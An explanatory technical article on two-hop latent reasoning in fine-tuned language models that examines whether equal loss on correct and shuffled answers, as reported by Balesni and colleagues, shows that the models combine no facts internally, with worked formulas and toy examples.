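# Whether equal loss on correct and shuffled answers shows that a fine-tuned language model does no latent reasoning

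## What are latent reasoning, two-hop questions and loss?

A language model does latent reasoning when it combines pieces of information internally to reach an answer, without writing the intermediate steps. Researchers usually start testing for this ability with the simplest case, a question that needs two facts. They teach the model both facts, then ask the question without letting it write out its reasoning.

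One way to score the outcome is to compare the model's loss on the correct answers with its loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. Loss is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to an answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found the two losses nearly equal and concluded that their models had completely failed at latent reasoning. Whether equal losses support that conclusion depends a lot on what "latent reasoning" means, and people use the phrase for at least three different claims.

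The example used throughout comes from the same paper. Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The question is, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

Each of the two statements is a one-hop fact, a single stored relation between two things. The question is a two-hop question because its answer requires both facts. Hay is the bridge entity, the item that links them, and the question never names Hay. A human reader easily gets from "Russ's spouse" to Hay, and from Hay to Showing. It is much less clear that a language model can do the same when "Showing" has to be the first thing it produces.

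### Storing facts and combining them

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define pretraining as the stage in which a model picks up knowledge of language and the world by repeatedly predicting tokens in vast amounts of text. One of their examples is the sentence "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf". A model that predicts the last two words well has stored something about who wrote the book. The model answers questions in the same way. It takes in the question as text, and its probabilities for the next token determine how the answer begins.

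Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller, selected set of texts, and experimenters can use it to add facts of their own. After enough examples in various wordings, a model that had no information about Russ will answer "Who is Russ married to?" with "Hay", and "In which city was Hay born?" with "Showing". These are one-hop questions, and fine-tuned models generally answer them correctly.

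Experimenters can ask the two-hop question in two ways. They can tell the model to answer step by step, in which case it writes out that the person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing. These written steps are a chain of thought. Once the word "Hay" is in the text, it is part of the input for every later token, and only a one-hop question about Hay remains. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) makes this point about a similar task, where asking for the intermediate person first splits the problem into two explicit one-hop questions. Or experimenters can tell the model to answer directly, with no text before or after the answer. The word "Hay" then never appears in the text, so any use the model makes of Hay has to happen inside the network.

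That is harder than it sounds, because most current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers in a fixed order to produce each token. To get from Russ to Showing in one pass, the network must first retrieve Hay in some layer and then use Hay to retrieve Showing in a later one. If the network stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, the pass has already gone through that layer by the time it retrieves Hay.

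Balesni and colleagues suspect a further obstacle, that an internal state suited to producing a word may not be in the right form for looking something up. In training, the model learned to produce "Hay" when the text was about Russ, and to take "Hay" as an input when the text was about birthplaces. A chain of thought removes this problem because the model writes the word out and reads it back in.

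### Why experimenters invent the facts

Real facts are poor material for testing latent reasoning because a model can answer correctly without it. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula. A model that completes this correctly may have first identified Stevie Wonder as the singer. It may also have met a sentence in pretraining that mentions the song and the mother together, or learned a loose association between the two names that doesn't involve the singer. Checking which texts the model saw is hard because, as Balesni and colleagues note, searching and filtering something as large as a pretraining corpus is notoriously difficult.

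The example of Russ and Hay avoids this problem. The experimenters made up the fact that Russ's spouse was born in Showing, so the model cannot have memorised the answer from pretraining. They can also put the marriage and the birthplace in separate training documents and keep the two-hop question out of the training set, so that no document links Russ to Showing. Invented facts like these, which the model can have learned only in the experiment's own fine-tuning, are called synthetic facts.

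In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) instead used real facts but joined them in combinations that hardly anyone would have written down. For example, one question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) drew chains of facts from the public database Wikidata and discarded any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two non-neighbouring items. This filter makes memorisation less likely but can't rule it out, because Wikidata doesn't record everything on the internet.

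Detkov and colleagues took another precaution, which any such test needs. Before scoring a model on a chain of facts stored in its weights, they asked it a separate question about each fact and dropped the chain if it got any of them wrong. A model that never learned where Hay was born will fail the question about Russ's spouse, even if it can combine facts it knows.

A drawback of inventing facts is that a model may not use what it learns in a brief fine-tuning the same way it uses what it learned in pretraining, so the results of even a clean experiment on Russ and Hay might apply only to fine-tuned facts.

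### Loss, and how it differs from accuracy

Take the simplest case, in which the answer is a single token. Let p be the probability that the model gives to that token after reading the question. The loss on that question is

loss = −ln p

the negative natural logarithm of p, measured in units called nats. If the model gives "Showing" a probability of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69. A probability of 1 would bring it to zero.

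Suppose the model has narrowed the answer down to 243 cities and spreads its probability evenly over them. Each city gets 1/243, so the loss is ln 243, or 5.49 nats. Balesni and colleagues held back 243 pairs of linked facts for testing. If each pair has its own city, 5.49 is the loss of a model that has learned which cities can be answers but not which city belongs to which person.

A model that is confidently wrong has a higher loss than one that guesses evenly. Loss has no upper limit, and a model that puts nearly all its probability on the wrong city, leaving "Showing" with one chance in ten thousand, has a loss of 9.21.

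The loss here covers only the answer. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, call this the answer-only loss, to distinguish it from the next-token loss used in ordinary language-model training, which averages over every token of the text. Names often take more than one token ("Charles Darwin" takes at least two), and then the loss has to combine several probabilities. Balesni and colleagues avoided this by choosing names that are single tokens for Llama 3, one of their models, which is why they have a city called Showing.

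Accuracy, the more familiar score, counts a question as answered only when the correct answer is the model's top prediction, and ignores the rest of the probabilities. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) points out that accuracy therefore doesn't measure the margin by which the top token wins. It also doesn't measure how close a lower-ranked answer came to being first. If the model gives the correct city, "Showing", a probability of 0.02 and some other city 0.03, accuracy on this question is zero, as it would be for a model that had learned nothing. But 0.02 is almost five times the even guess of 1/243, and the loss is 3.91 nats, well below the 5.49 for an even guess. Loss can thus show that the model favours the right city even when it doesn't rank it first, which is a good reason to look at loss when accuracy is stuck at chance.

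Loss is a finer measure than accuracy on a single question, but researchers average it over all the questions in a test set, and the average does not show how the model did on any particular one. Suppose a test has two questions. One model gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, so its losses are 0.11 and 6.91, which average to 3.51. Another model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.03 both times and ranks some other city higher, so its loss is 3.51 on each question. The two models have the same average loss, but the first has an accuracy of 50% and the second has an accuracy of zero.

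### Three claims under one name

Someone who says that a model does latent reasoning about Russ and Hay might mean any of the following.

(a) The model's answers reflect the correct combination of the facts. When asked for the birthplace of Russ's spouse, it favours Showing because Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born there.

(b) The network computes an intermediate step internally, whether or not that step affects its answer. For example, it might retrieve Hay when it processes "Russ's spouse".

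(c) The model could combine such facts under other training or other prompting, whatever it does now.

The evidence suggests that a network can retrieve Hay without going on to use it, so (a) and (b) need to be kept separate. Yang and colleagues examined the internal states of LLaMA-2 models at the point where the prompt has just described the bridge entity, and translated those states into probabilities over words. To test the first hop, they changed prompts so that they described the bridge entity, such as Stevie Wonder ("the singer of 'Superstition'"), instead of someone else ("the singer of 'Thriller'"). The internal signal for the bridge entity's name rose in about 70% of cases. To test the second hop, they boosted that signal artificially and checked whether the model's completion moved closer to the one it gives when the prompt names the entity outright. It did so in 60% of cases,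 compared with the 50% expected by chance. They said that the pathway they were looking for might not be the one that largely determines the output. They were therefore testing for internal steps, claim (b), and could find them even in a model that gave the wrong answer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on facts made of abstract symbols. The lower layers built a usable representation of the bridge entity, but the upper layers could use it only if the second fact had already appeared as the second half of some two-hop example in training. If that fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued. In the running example, the network would represent Hay but fail to use it to retrieve the second fact, so claim (b) is true of the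 network and claim (a) is false.

The same networks show why (c) should be considered separately. Zhang and colleagues took a model that failed on these two-hop questions and trained its upper layers further on one-hop facts only, which they fed in as internal states instead of words. The model's accuracy on the questions improved substantially without any additional two-hop examples. Its earlier failure therefore did not show that it would be unable to combine the facts after a bit more training.

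Prompting can also change how accurately the same model answers. Greenblatt had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answer two-hop questions about real facts with no chain of thought, then repeated the test with irrelevant filler, a count from 1 to 300, after each question. Accuracy rose from 17% to 31%. Balesni and colleagues have such cases in mind when they warn that "negative results may miss latent capabilities". Their warning concerns claim (c), although their paper's best-known result concerns claim (a).

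One of the three claims can therefore be false while the others are true. If a model's answers show no trace of the right combination, then (a) is false for that model on those questions, but the network may still be retrieving Hay, and a different prompt or further training may still get it to Showing. The following sections cover what equal losses show about each claim.

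## How is the loss on shuffled answers computed, and what does it measure?

The loss on shuffled answers is a baseline for interpreting the loss on correct answers. Suppose a model's loss on two-hop questions is 7 nats. The model may give the correct cities no more probability than other cities. Or it may give them clearly more, but put most of its probability on starting the answer with some other word, such as "The". Comparing the two losses helps tell these cases apart, because the model, the questions and the list of answers stay the same and only the pairing changes.

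### The procedure

After fine-tuning the model on the one-hop facts, the experimenter

1. gives it each two-hop question, tells it to answer directly, and records the probability p of the correct answer;
2. averages −ln p over the questions, which gives the correct loss;
3. puts the answers in random order and deals them out again, one to each question;
4. looks up the probability of each newly assigned answer after the same question and averages −ln p again, which gives the shuffled loss;
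5. subtracts the correct loss from the shuffled loss, which gives the loss gap.

Another couple in the data of Balesni and colleagues is Virgin and Ha, who was born in Active. A shuffle might pair the question about Russ's spouse with Active instead of the correct answer, Showing. If the model gives Showing a probability of 0.02 after that question and Active 0.004, the shuffle raises the loss on the question's answer from 3.91 to 5.52 nats. If the model gives both cities the same probability, the loss stays the same.

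Balesni and colleagues repeated the comparison throughout fine-tuning for Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. They reported only accuracy for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The comparison requires computing the probability of any chosen answer, even one the model would never produce, and they could do that only for Llama and Qwen.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans had all worked on an earlier paper that used a similar test, *The Reversal Curse* (2023). In it, Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They then gave the models the description and compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the fine-tuning set. Across 30 pairs of names and descriptions, they detected no difference. A shuffle, by contrast, uses every answer exactly once.

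### The formula

Number the questions from 1 to n, and give each answer the number of the question it belongs to. Let M(i,j) be the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to answer j after question i. These values form a table with a row for each question and a column for each answer. With 243 questions the table has 59,049 entries, and the 243 correct pairs lie on its diagonal. The correct loss is minus the mean of the diagonal:

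correct loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ M(i,i)

A shuffle π assigns answer π(i) to question i. It picks one entry from each row and one from each column:

shuffled loss for π = −(1/n) Σᵢ M(i,π(i))

Hoeffding (1951), in *A Combinatorial Central Limit Theorem*, studied sums of this kind, and their average is easy to find. In a random shuffle, each answer has a probability of 1/n of landing on any given question, so every entry of the table counts equally. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the shuffled loss is therefore minus the mean of the whole table:

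average shuffled loss = −(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ M(i,j)

Subtracting the correct loss gives the loss gap:

loss gap = (1/n) Σᵢ M(i,i) − (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ M(i,j)

The gap is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of the table. Because these are means of logarithms, the gap corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. A gap of 0.69 nats means that the geometric mean probability of the correct answers is twice that of the whole table, and a gap of 0.1 nats means that it is about 10% higher.

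### What the shuffle cancels

Suppose that every entry of the table is the sum of a number that depends only on the question and a number that depends only on the answer:

M(i,j) = u(i) + v(j)

The model may then find Crystal a likelier answer than Nobody (both are cities in the experiment), but the ratio between their probabilities is the same whichever person the question is about. For any shuffle π,

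Σᵢ M(i,π(i)) = Σᵢ u(i) + Σᵢ v(π(i)) = Σᵢ u(i) + Σⱼ v(j)

The last step holds because π uses each answer exactly once, so it only changes the order in which the v's are added. The correct pairing is one of the possible orders, so every shuffled loss exactly equals the correct loss and the gap is zero. If random answers are instead drawn independently, as in the test by Berglund and colleagues, a popular answer may come up twice and an unpopular one not at all, so the v's cancel only on average.

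The v's represent how popular each answer is regardless of the question. The invented cities are named with ordinary English words, and a model may give some of them a higher probability after any question. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) addresses a related problem in multiple-choice tests by reweighting each option according to its prior probability in that kind of task. In the shuffled comparison, the other questions in the test provide that correction.

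Each u represents how much probability the model gives to the listed answers overall after a particular question. An oddly worded question might leave the model unsure that a city name should come next, which lowers every entry in that row. Learning the answer format affects all the rows. As the model learns in fine-tuning to reply with a bare city name, every entry in the table rises and both losses fall. Someone who watched only the correct loss might mistake this for progress in reasoning. Balesni and colleagues found that their correct loss levelled off well above zero and stayed close to the shuffled loss throughout training.

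Real tables rarely have exactly this form, but it is possible to separate out the part that does. Han (2024), in *An Introduction to Permutation Processes (version 0.5)*, subtracts from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds back the mean of the whole table. Call the remainder D(i,j). It is zero everywhere if M(i,j) = u(i) + v(j). Han shows that the remainders alone determine how far the sum for any particular pairing lies from the average over all shuffles. Applied to the correct pairing, this gives

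loss gap = (1/n) Σᵢ D(i,i)

The gap is how much the model favours an answer after its own question, on average, beyond what the question's general level and the answer's general popularity would predict. Only a link between particular questions and their answers can make it positive. The formula does not distinguish links that come from reasoning from those with other sources, such as memorised answers.

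### A test with three questions

For example, the correct answers to three questions about the spouses of Russ, Virgin and Just are the cities Showing, Active and Crystal. Four imaginary models give one city a probability of 0.8 after every question and the other two 0.1 each. The models differ only in which city gets 0.8 for a given question.

| Model | Favoured for Russ | Favoured for Virgin | Favoured for Just | Correct loss | Average shuffled loss | Loss gap |
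|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Showing | Showing | Showing | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Correct | Showing | Active | Crystal | 0.22 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| Displaced | Active | Crystal | Showing | 2.30 | 1.61 | −0.69 |
| Swapping | Showing | Crystal | Active | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0 |

The average shuffled loss is the same for all four because every row of every table contains ln 0.8 once and ln 0.1 twice, which average −1.61.

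The constant model ignores the question. Its table has the form u(i) + v(j), so its gap must be zero. The correct model has a loss of only −ln 0.8, or 0.22, on each question. The displaced model always favours a particular wrong city, so each correct answer gets 0.1 and the gap is negative. It does worse than the baseline although its answers depend on the question just as strongly as the correct model's do. (Whether real models make confident errors of this sort is a matter for a later section.)

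The swapping model answers the question about Russ correctly and exchanges the cities of the other two. The 1.39 it gains on that question exactly offsets the 0.69 it loses on each of the others, so its gap is zero, like the constant model's. Both models also get one question in three right. But the swapping model gives a different answer to every question, so a zero gap doesn't show that a model's output is independent of the question, although independence does guarantee a zero gap.

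The individual shuffles do distinguish the two models. There are six ways to pair three answers with three questions. For the constant model all six give a loss of 1.61. For the swapping model one gives 0.22, three give 1.61 and two give 2.30. Han derives the variance of such sums, and for the shuffled loss it comes to

variance = Σᵢ Σⱼ D(i,j)² / (n²(n − 1))

This spread is zero only if every D(i,j) is zero, in which case the question has no effect on the relative probabilities of the answers. An experimenter who reports only the average shuffled loss discards this information. A wide spread would still be weak evidence of reasoning, because any chance association between a person's name and a city adds to it.

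### The link to mutual information

Mutual information is the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. For a question x and an answer y it is the average of

ln [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

over the pairs as they actually occur. It is never negative, and it is zero only if x and y are independent. If the loss gap were an upper limit on mutual information, a gap of zero would force the mutual information to be zero too, and equal losses would prove independence after all.

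The idea is tempting because the gap has the same form as a known upper limit. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, proposed a "contrastive log-ratio upper bound" on mutual information, for use in training networks to make two variables less dependent on each other:

E over true pairs [ln p(y|x)] − E over independent pairs [ln p(y|x)]

E is an average, and x and y are drawn separately in an independent pair. They estimate the bound from n pairs by taking the mean log-probability of the true pairs and subtracting the mean over all n² combinations. With M(i,j) in place of ln p, this is exactly the loss gap. They proved that the bound is never below the mutual information and equals it only if x and y are independent.

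The proof assumes that p(y|x) is the true probability of y given x. A language model supplies its own probabilities q(y|x), which may be wrong. Cheng and colleagues also covered this case. They showed that the expression remains an upper bound if and only if

KL(p(x)p(y) ‖ q(x,y)) ≥ KL(p(x,y) ‖ q(x,y))

where q(x,y) = p(x)q(y|x), and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In other words, the model's distribution must be at least as close to the true pairing as it is to random pairing.

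Suppose a two-hop test has n equally likely questions, each with its own answer. The right-hand side of the condition is then the correct loss, and the left-hand side is the average shuffled loss minus ln n. So the condition holds only if the average shuffled loss exceeds the correct loss by at least ln n, which is 5.49 nats for 243 questions. A gap near zero falls far short of that. To reach 5.49 nats, a model that spread the rest of its probability evenly over the other cities would have to give the correct city a probability of about 0.5.

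There is little reason to expect a fine-tuned model to meet this condition. Cheng and colleagues train q on examples of the pairs whose mutual information they want to estimate, which brings q closer to the true pairing. In a two-hop test, the experimenters deliberately keep the tested pairs out of training. They train the model on one-hop facts, and perhaps on two-hop questions about other people, to find out whether this improves its probabilities on the held-out questions.

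The bound would also be on the wrong quantity, the mutual information between the questions and their correct answers. This is ln n for every model, because each question has exactly one correct answer and no two share it. Testing whether the model uses the question requires the mutual information between the question and the model's own answer. For that quantity the model's probabilities are the true ones, so the theorem applies, but the averages must be taken over the answers the model would give instead of the correct ones. In the three-question test, this mutual information is zero for the constant model and 0.46 nats for each of the other three, including the swapping model, which has a gap of zero.

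### Choices in the shuffling

A shuffle may by chance return an answer to its own question. This happens to one question per shuffle on average, however many questions there are. Some experimenters may prefer to forbid it, so that every shuffled pair is a wrong one. The baseline is then the mean of the entries off the diagonal. Since the diagonal makes up 1/n of the table,

mean of table = (1/n) × diagonal mean + ((n − 1)/n) × off-diagonal mean

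and rearranging shows that forbidding own answers multiplies the expected gap by n/(n − 1). With 243 questions this adds 0.4%, which hardly matters. With 20 questions it adds 5%, and with three it adds half, raising the correct model's gap from 1.39 to 2.08. The factor cannot turn a zero gap into a positive one.

Repeated answers have a larger effect. In a later experiment, Balesni and colleagues gave fictional people favourite programming languages and asked about real attributes of those languages, such as the creator or the paradigm. Each language may have a different creator, but many share a paradigm. Suppose a test has 20 such questions and only two possible answers, each correct for ten of them. Half of the shuffled pairs are then still correct. If a model assigns probability 0.8 to the right answer and 0.2 to the wrong one, the gap between its loss on shuffled and correct answers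 is 0.69, although the difference in loss between a wrong and a right answer is 1.39. If all 20 questions had the same answer, the gap would be zero however well the model reasoned. To correct for this, the experimenter can prevent each question from receiving any copy of its correct answer, including copies that come from other questions.

Whether to use one shuffle or many depends on the length of the answers. When each answer is a single token, each of the 243 runs that produce the correct loss also gives the probabilities of all the answers. Together, these runs provide the full table, so the experimenter can compute the average over all shuffles exactly. Longer answers need a separate calculation for each pair, up to 59,049 of them, which makes sampling more attractive. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of their estimate that compares each pair with one randomly chosen partner. This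 version is right on average, but in their simulations it varied more than the one that uses the full table.

Repeating the shuffle many times also allows a significance test. *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) describes the method for classifiers. The experimenter relabels the data many times, computes the error each time, and compares these errors with the error on the original labels. If very few shuffles give a loss as low as the correct loss, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If many shuffles do, that doesn't establish independence, as the swapping model shows. How large a gap the test can miss depends on its statistical precision, which needs separate treatment.

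A shuffling test can measure two different things, depending on whether the experimenter retrains the model. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains the difference for classifiers. Shuffling only the test labels after training tests whether that particular classifier beats chance, while shuffling all the labels and training a new classifier each time tests whether any classifier could learn to beat chance. The two-hop comparison shuffles only the test answers and doesn't retrain the fine-tuned model, so it tests what this model does, which was claim (a) in the previous section, and not what the model could do after other training.

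### Shuffling within groups

All 243 questions in the main experiment ask for the city where someone's spouse was born. If a test mixes kinds of question, shuffled loss can exceed correct loss even when the model can't match answers to individual questions. Suppose ten questions have cities as answers and ten have years, and a model has learned only which kind of answer each question takes. It gives each of the ten answers of the right kind a probability of 0.0999 and each of the others 0.0001, so its correct loss is 2.30 nats. Shuffling all 20 answers gives, on average, half of the questions an answer of the wrong kind, at a loss of 9.21 nats each. The average shuffled loss is therefore 5.76 nats, which is 3.45 more than the correct loss.

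If the experimenter shuffles cities only among the city questions and years only among the year questions, the gap is zero, as it should be. The block of city questions and city answers has the form u(i) + v(j), and so does the block for years, although the table as a whole does not.

Permutation tests in other settings also shuffle labels within groups. *Discriminative calibration* (2023), which concerns checks on Bayesian computation, shows that permuting labels within each batch of simulations gives a valid test, while permuting them across all batches does not. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020), which compares a classifier's performance on two populations, argues that permuting positive and negative examples separately requires weaker assumptions than permuting them together. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which trains classifiers on the internal states of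 language models, shuffles labels separately within each group of related scenarios in each of its 1,000 permutations.

Groups can be too small. Shuffling tests only the links it breaks, so if every group contained a single question, the answers would never move and the gap would always be zero. The right group contains answers that a model without the ability being tested would have no basis for choosing between. For facts learned from the same document, that may mean shuffling only among the names in that document.

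### Which probabilities to use

The experimenter can take the probabilities over the model's full vocabulary or only over the valid answers. When Balesni and colleagues tested open-weight models without a chain of thought, they allowed only tokens that belonged to valid answers, plus the tokens that end a reply. This restriction can change accuracy, because a city ranked second to "The" moves to first, but it doesn't change the loss gap. If the allowed tokens have a total probability of S(i) after question i, the restriction divides each of their probabilities by S(i), which adds −ln S(i) to every log-probability in that row. This changes u(i), which cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. For example, when S(i) is 0.5 for every question, both losses fall by 0.69 and the gap stays the same.

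The restriction does make the losses themselves easier to interpret. If all n answers are different, the average shuffled loss can't be lower than ln n, because the probabilities a model gives them sum to at most 1 and so average at most 1/n. A correct loss below 5.49 nats on 243 questions therefore shows a positive gap without a shuffle. A loss above 5.49 is ambiguous over the full vocabulary, because the model may only be putting probability on words that aren't cities.

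The gap also depends on how concentrated the model's probabilities are. A model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. Halving all the scores makes the probabilities more even and exactly halves the gap, without changing the ranking of the answers. A model with twice the gap of another hasn't necessarily done more reasoning.

When an answer has several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of those tokens, each computed after the preceding ones. Long answers usually have lower totals than short ones, but if the effect of length is the same after every question, it is part of v(j) and cancels. Dividing each answer's total by its number of tokens can create a false difference between correct and shuffled answers. Suppose a test has two questions, and both answers have a log-probability of −1 after question 1 and −3 after question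 2, so the model has no preference between them. Answer 1 is one token long and answer 2 is two tokens long. With whole-answer totals, either pairing gives an average loss of 2. With averages per token, the correct pairing gives (1 + 1.5)/2 = 1.25 and the reversed pairing gives (0.5 + 3)/2 = 1.75, a difference that comes entirely from the lengths. Dividing the total loss on the test by the total number of answer tokens avoids this, because every shuffle contains the same answers.

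Longer answers are also more likely to have several acceptable forms. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of "computer" and "PC", which can mean the same thing but compete for probability. If a model always splits its probability between two forms in the same proportion, the loss on the listed form rises by the same amount after every question, and the gap between correct and shuffled answers doesn't change. But if the model switches to the unlisted form only when it has found the right answer, the comparison will miss those correct answers.

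## Which experiment took equal losses as a sign of absent reasoning?

In *The Two-Hop Curse* (November 2024), Balesni and colleagues reported an experiment in which fine-tuned models had nearly the same loss on correct and shuffled answers. They called this a "complete failure of latent reasoning". They revised the paper, now titled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, in 2025. The revision kept the experiment and its result but drew an almost completely different conclusion about language models in general.

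### The training data

The experimenters invented 693 triplets of a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's birth city, such as Russ, Hay and Showing. For each triplet they could write four kinds of training example: a question about the marriage, a question about the birthplace, the two-hop question answered with a chain of thought, and the two-hop question answered with only the city. Templates supplied 30 wordings of each.

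They then divided the triplets into two sets. For 450 of them, the model trained on all four kinds of example. For the other 243 it trained only on the two one-hop facts, and the experimenters kept the two-hop questions for the test. Multiplying out gives the size of the training set:

| Kind of example | 450 triplets with two-hop training | 243 held-out triplets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 13,500 | 7,290 | 20,790 |
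| Birthplace | 13,500 | 7,290 | 20,790 |
| Two-hop, with chain of thought | 13,500 | 0 | 13,500 |
| Two-hop, answered directly | 13,500 | 0 | 13,500 |
| Total | 54,000 | 14,580 | 68,580 |

The 450 triplets were meant to teach the model a general method for answering two-hop questions directly, using thousands of examples. The held-out triplets tested whether it had learned one. Each question and its answer formed a separate training document, so no document linked a held-out person to the right city.

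Training lasted one epoch, a single pass through the data, so each held-out fact appeared 30 times, each time in a different wording. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct trained on 16 examples at a time, for about 4,300 updates. The experimenters also fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the same data through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

### The test

Every test question came with the same kind of instruction as in training, either to answer step by step or to answer directly with no other text. The experimenters placed 20 worked examples before each question, drawn at random from the training data and kept the same throughout the test. The model always gave its most probable answer.

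When they scored the accuracy of direct answers from Llama and Qwen, they allowed only valid test answers as output. This was generous, because a model that would otherwise have named a city from the other set had to choose among the cities in the test. They also checked that a correct reply did not mention the bridge entity, since a model that wrote "Hay" before "Showing" would have been using a chain of thought.

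The one-hop test was also lenient, in a more important way. It reused questions from the model's training, so a perfect score shows that the model can repeat "Hay was born in Showing" when it gets a familiar question, but not that it can use the fact in an unfamiliar one.

### What the models did

All four models scored high on the one-hop questions, and Llama answered them perfectly. They also did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. GPT-4o did worse at this than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The paper describes this result as odd and suggests that OpenAI's service might produce knowledge that generalises less well in the larger model.

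The accuracy of all four models fell to chance when they had to answer directly. Someone guessing at random among 243 cities would get about one question right. Llama's accuracy, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds, was zero.

The experiment also compared losses, which were available only for Llama and Qwen. In both models, the loss on the correct direct answers levelled off well above zero and stayed nearly identical to the loss on shuffled answers throughout training. For the two GPT models, the only evidence is accuracy. Those models might have slightly favoured the right cities without ranking them first, and the published results don't show whether they did.

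### How high the losses were

The paper shows the losses as curves and doesn't list their values. The plot of Llama's three runs has labels from 5.4 to 6.4 nats, which correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 220 and 1 in 600. The plot of Llama and Qwen together has labels from 4 to 10 nats.

Llama's range is consistent with a model that has learned which words are cities but not whose city is whose. Guessing evenly among the 243 different held-out cities would give a loss of 5.49 nats, near the bottom of the range. Guessing evenly among all 693 cities would give 6.54, just above the highest label. The loss need not be exactly 5.49, because nothing in training singled out the held-out cities as the possible answers. Llama was trained to give only the other 450 as bare answers, which could raise its loss on the held-out cities. The benchmark is even less exact for Qwen, whose tokenizer may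 split some of the names that are single tokens for Llama 3.

These benchmarks would change if some triplets shared a city, and the paper doesn't give the number of different cities. With 100 equally common cities, guessing uniformly would give a loss of 4.61 nats. But repeated cities could not explain why the two losses agree. With 100 cities, one shuffled pair in a hundred would be correct by chance, so the gap between the losses would shrink by 1%. Even with ten cities, it would shrink by only 10%.

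The baseline, according to one caption, is the loss on "randomly permuted test set responses". This shuffle keeps each city as frequent as before, so a model can't beat the baseline just by favoring popular cities. The paper doesn't specify how many permutations were used. With fewer permutations, the baseline is noisier and a small gap is harder to detect.

### Three training mixtures

Balesni and colleagues trained Llama on two reduced versions of the data to see how much each kind of training example contributed. One version left out the two-hop examples with a chain of thought but kept those with direct answers. The other kept only the one-hop facts.

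| Training mixture | One-hop accuracy | Two-hop accuracy with chain of thought | Two-hop, answered directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Perfect | High | Chance |
| No chain-of-thought examples | Similar to full | Much lower | Chance |
| One-hop facts only | Similar to full | Much lower | Chance |

Direct answers stayed at chance in both accuracy and loss in every case. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on a quirk of the full mixture, such as the chain-of-thought examples teaching the model to rely on written steps.

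The plot of these losses has a much taller axis, labeled from 5 to 25 nats. A loss of 25 is far worse than guessing evenly among any list of cities. The losses are probably this high because a model trained only on one-hop facts has learned to reply in sentences like "Hay was born in Showing", so it gives almost no probability to "Showing" as the first word. This format raises the loss on both correct and shuffled answers.

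The middle column deserves more attention than it received in the paper. After training on the reduced mixtures, Llama was much worse at combining the invented facts, even when it could write out the steps. Training on the full mixture brings out Llama 3's ability to reason in writing about facts it has learned, so the poor results don't show that it lacks this ability. With the same model and the same facts, poor performance at written two-hop reasoning depended on the training examples. Poor performance at latent two-hop reasoning might also depend on them, in ways that these three mixtures don't cover.

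When a commenter on their 2025 post suggested training on the one-hop facts first and the direct two-hop answers afterwards, Balesni and colleagues replied that they thought they had tried this order with fully synthetic facts and that it hadn't worked. They added that the data might need to be diverse enough before the order made a difference.

### From equal losses to "complete failure"

The authors did not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes to something like this:

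1. The model has learned both facts about each held-out person.
2. It understands the two-hop question and can combine the facts when it writes them down.
3. It has had a fair chance to learn to answer such questions directly.
4. If it combined the facts internally, it would give the correct answers more probability than the shuffled ones.
5. It gives them about the same probability.
6. Therefore it does not combine the facts internally.

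The experiment supports some of these steps much better than others.

There is good evidence that the model has learned the facts. Its success with a chain of thought is better evidence than its perfect one-hop scores, which come from questions it had already seen. To write that Russ's spouse, Hay, was born in Showing, the model has to retrieve both facts in a sentence it has never seen about Russ. The 30 wordings of each fact were meant to make this kind of use possible.

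The model's success with written reasoning also shows that it understands the question, so its failures can't come from misreading "Russ's spouse" or failing to identify which set of invented characters the question is about. This control works for the full mixture but is weaker for the two reduced ones, where performance with written reasoning also fell. The full mixture is therefore the fairest test of the three.

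It is much less certain that the model had a fair chance to learn to answer directly. Llama did see 13,500 direct answers to two-hop questions in training, and the test gave it 20 worked examples and the instructions it was used to. But a model can get all 13,500 answers right by memorising 450 person-city pairs. The paper notes elsewhere that the ordinary training loss rewards memorising an answer and reasoning towards it equally. With only 450 pairs to learn, memorising may be easier than reasoning.

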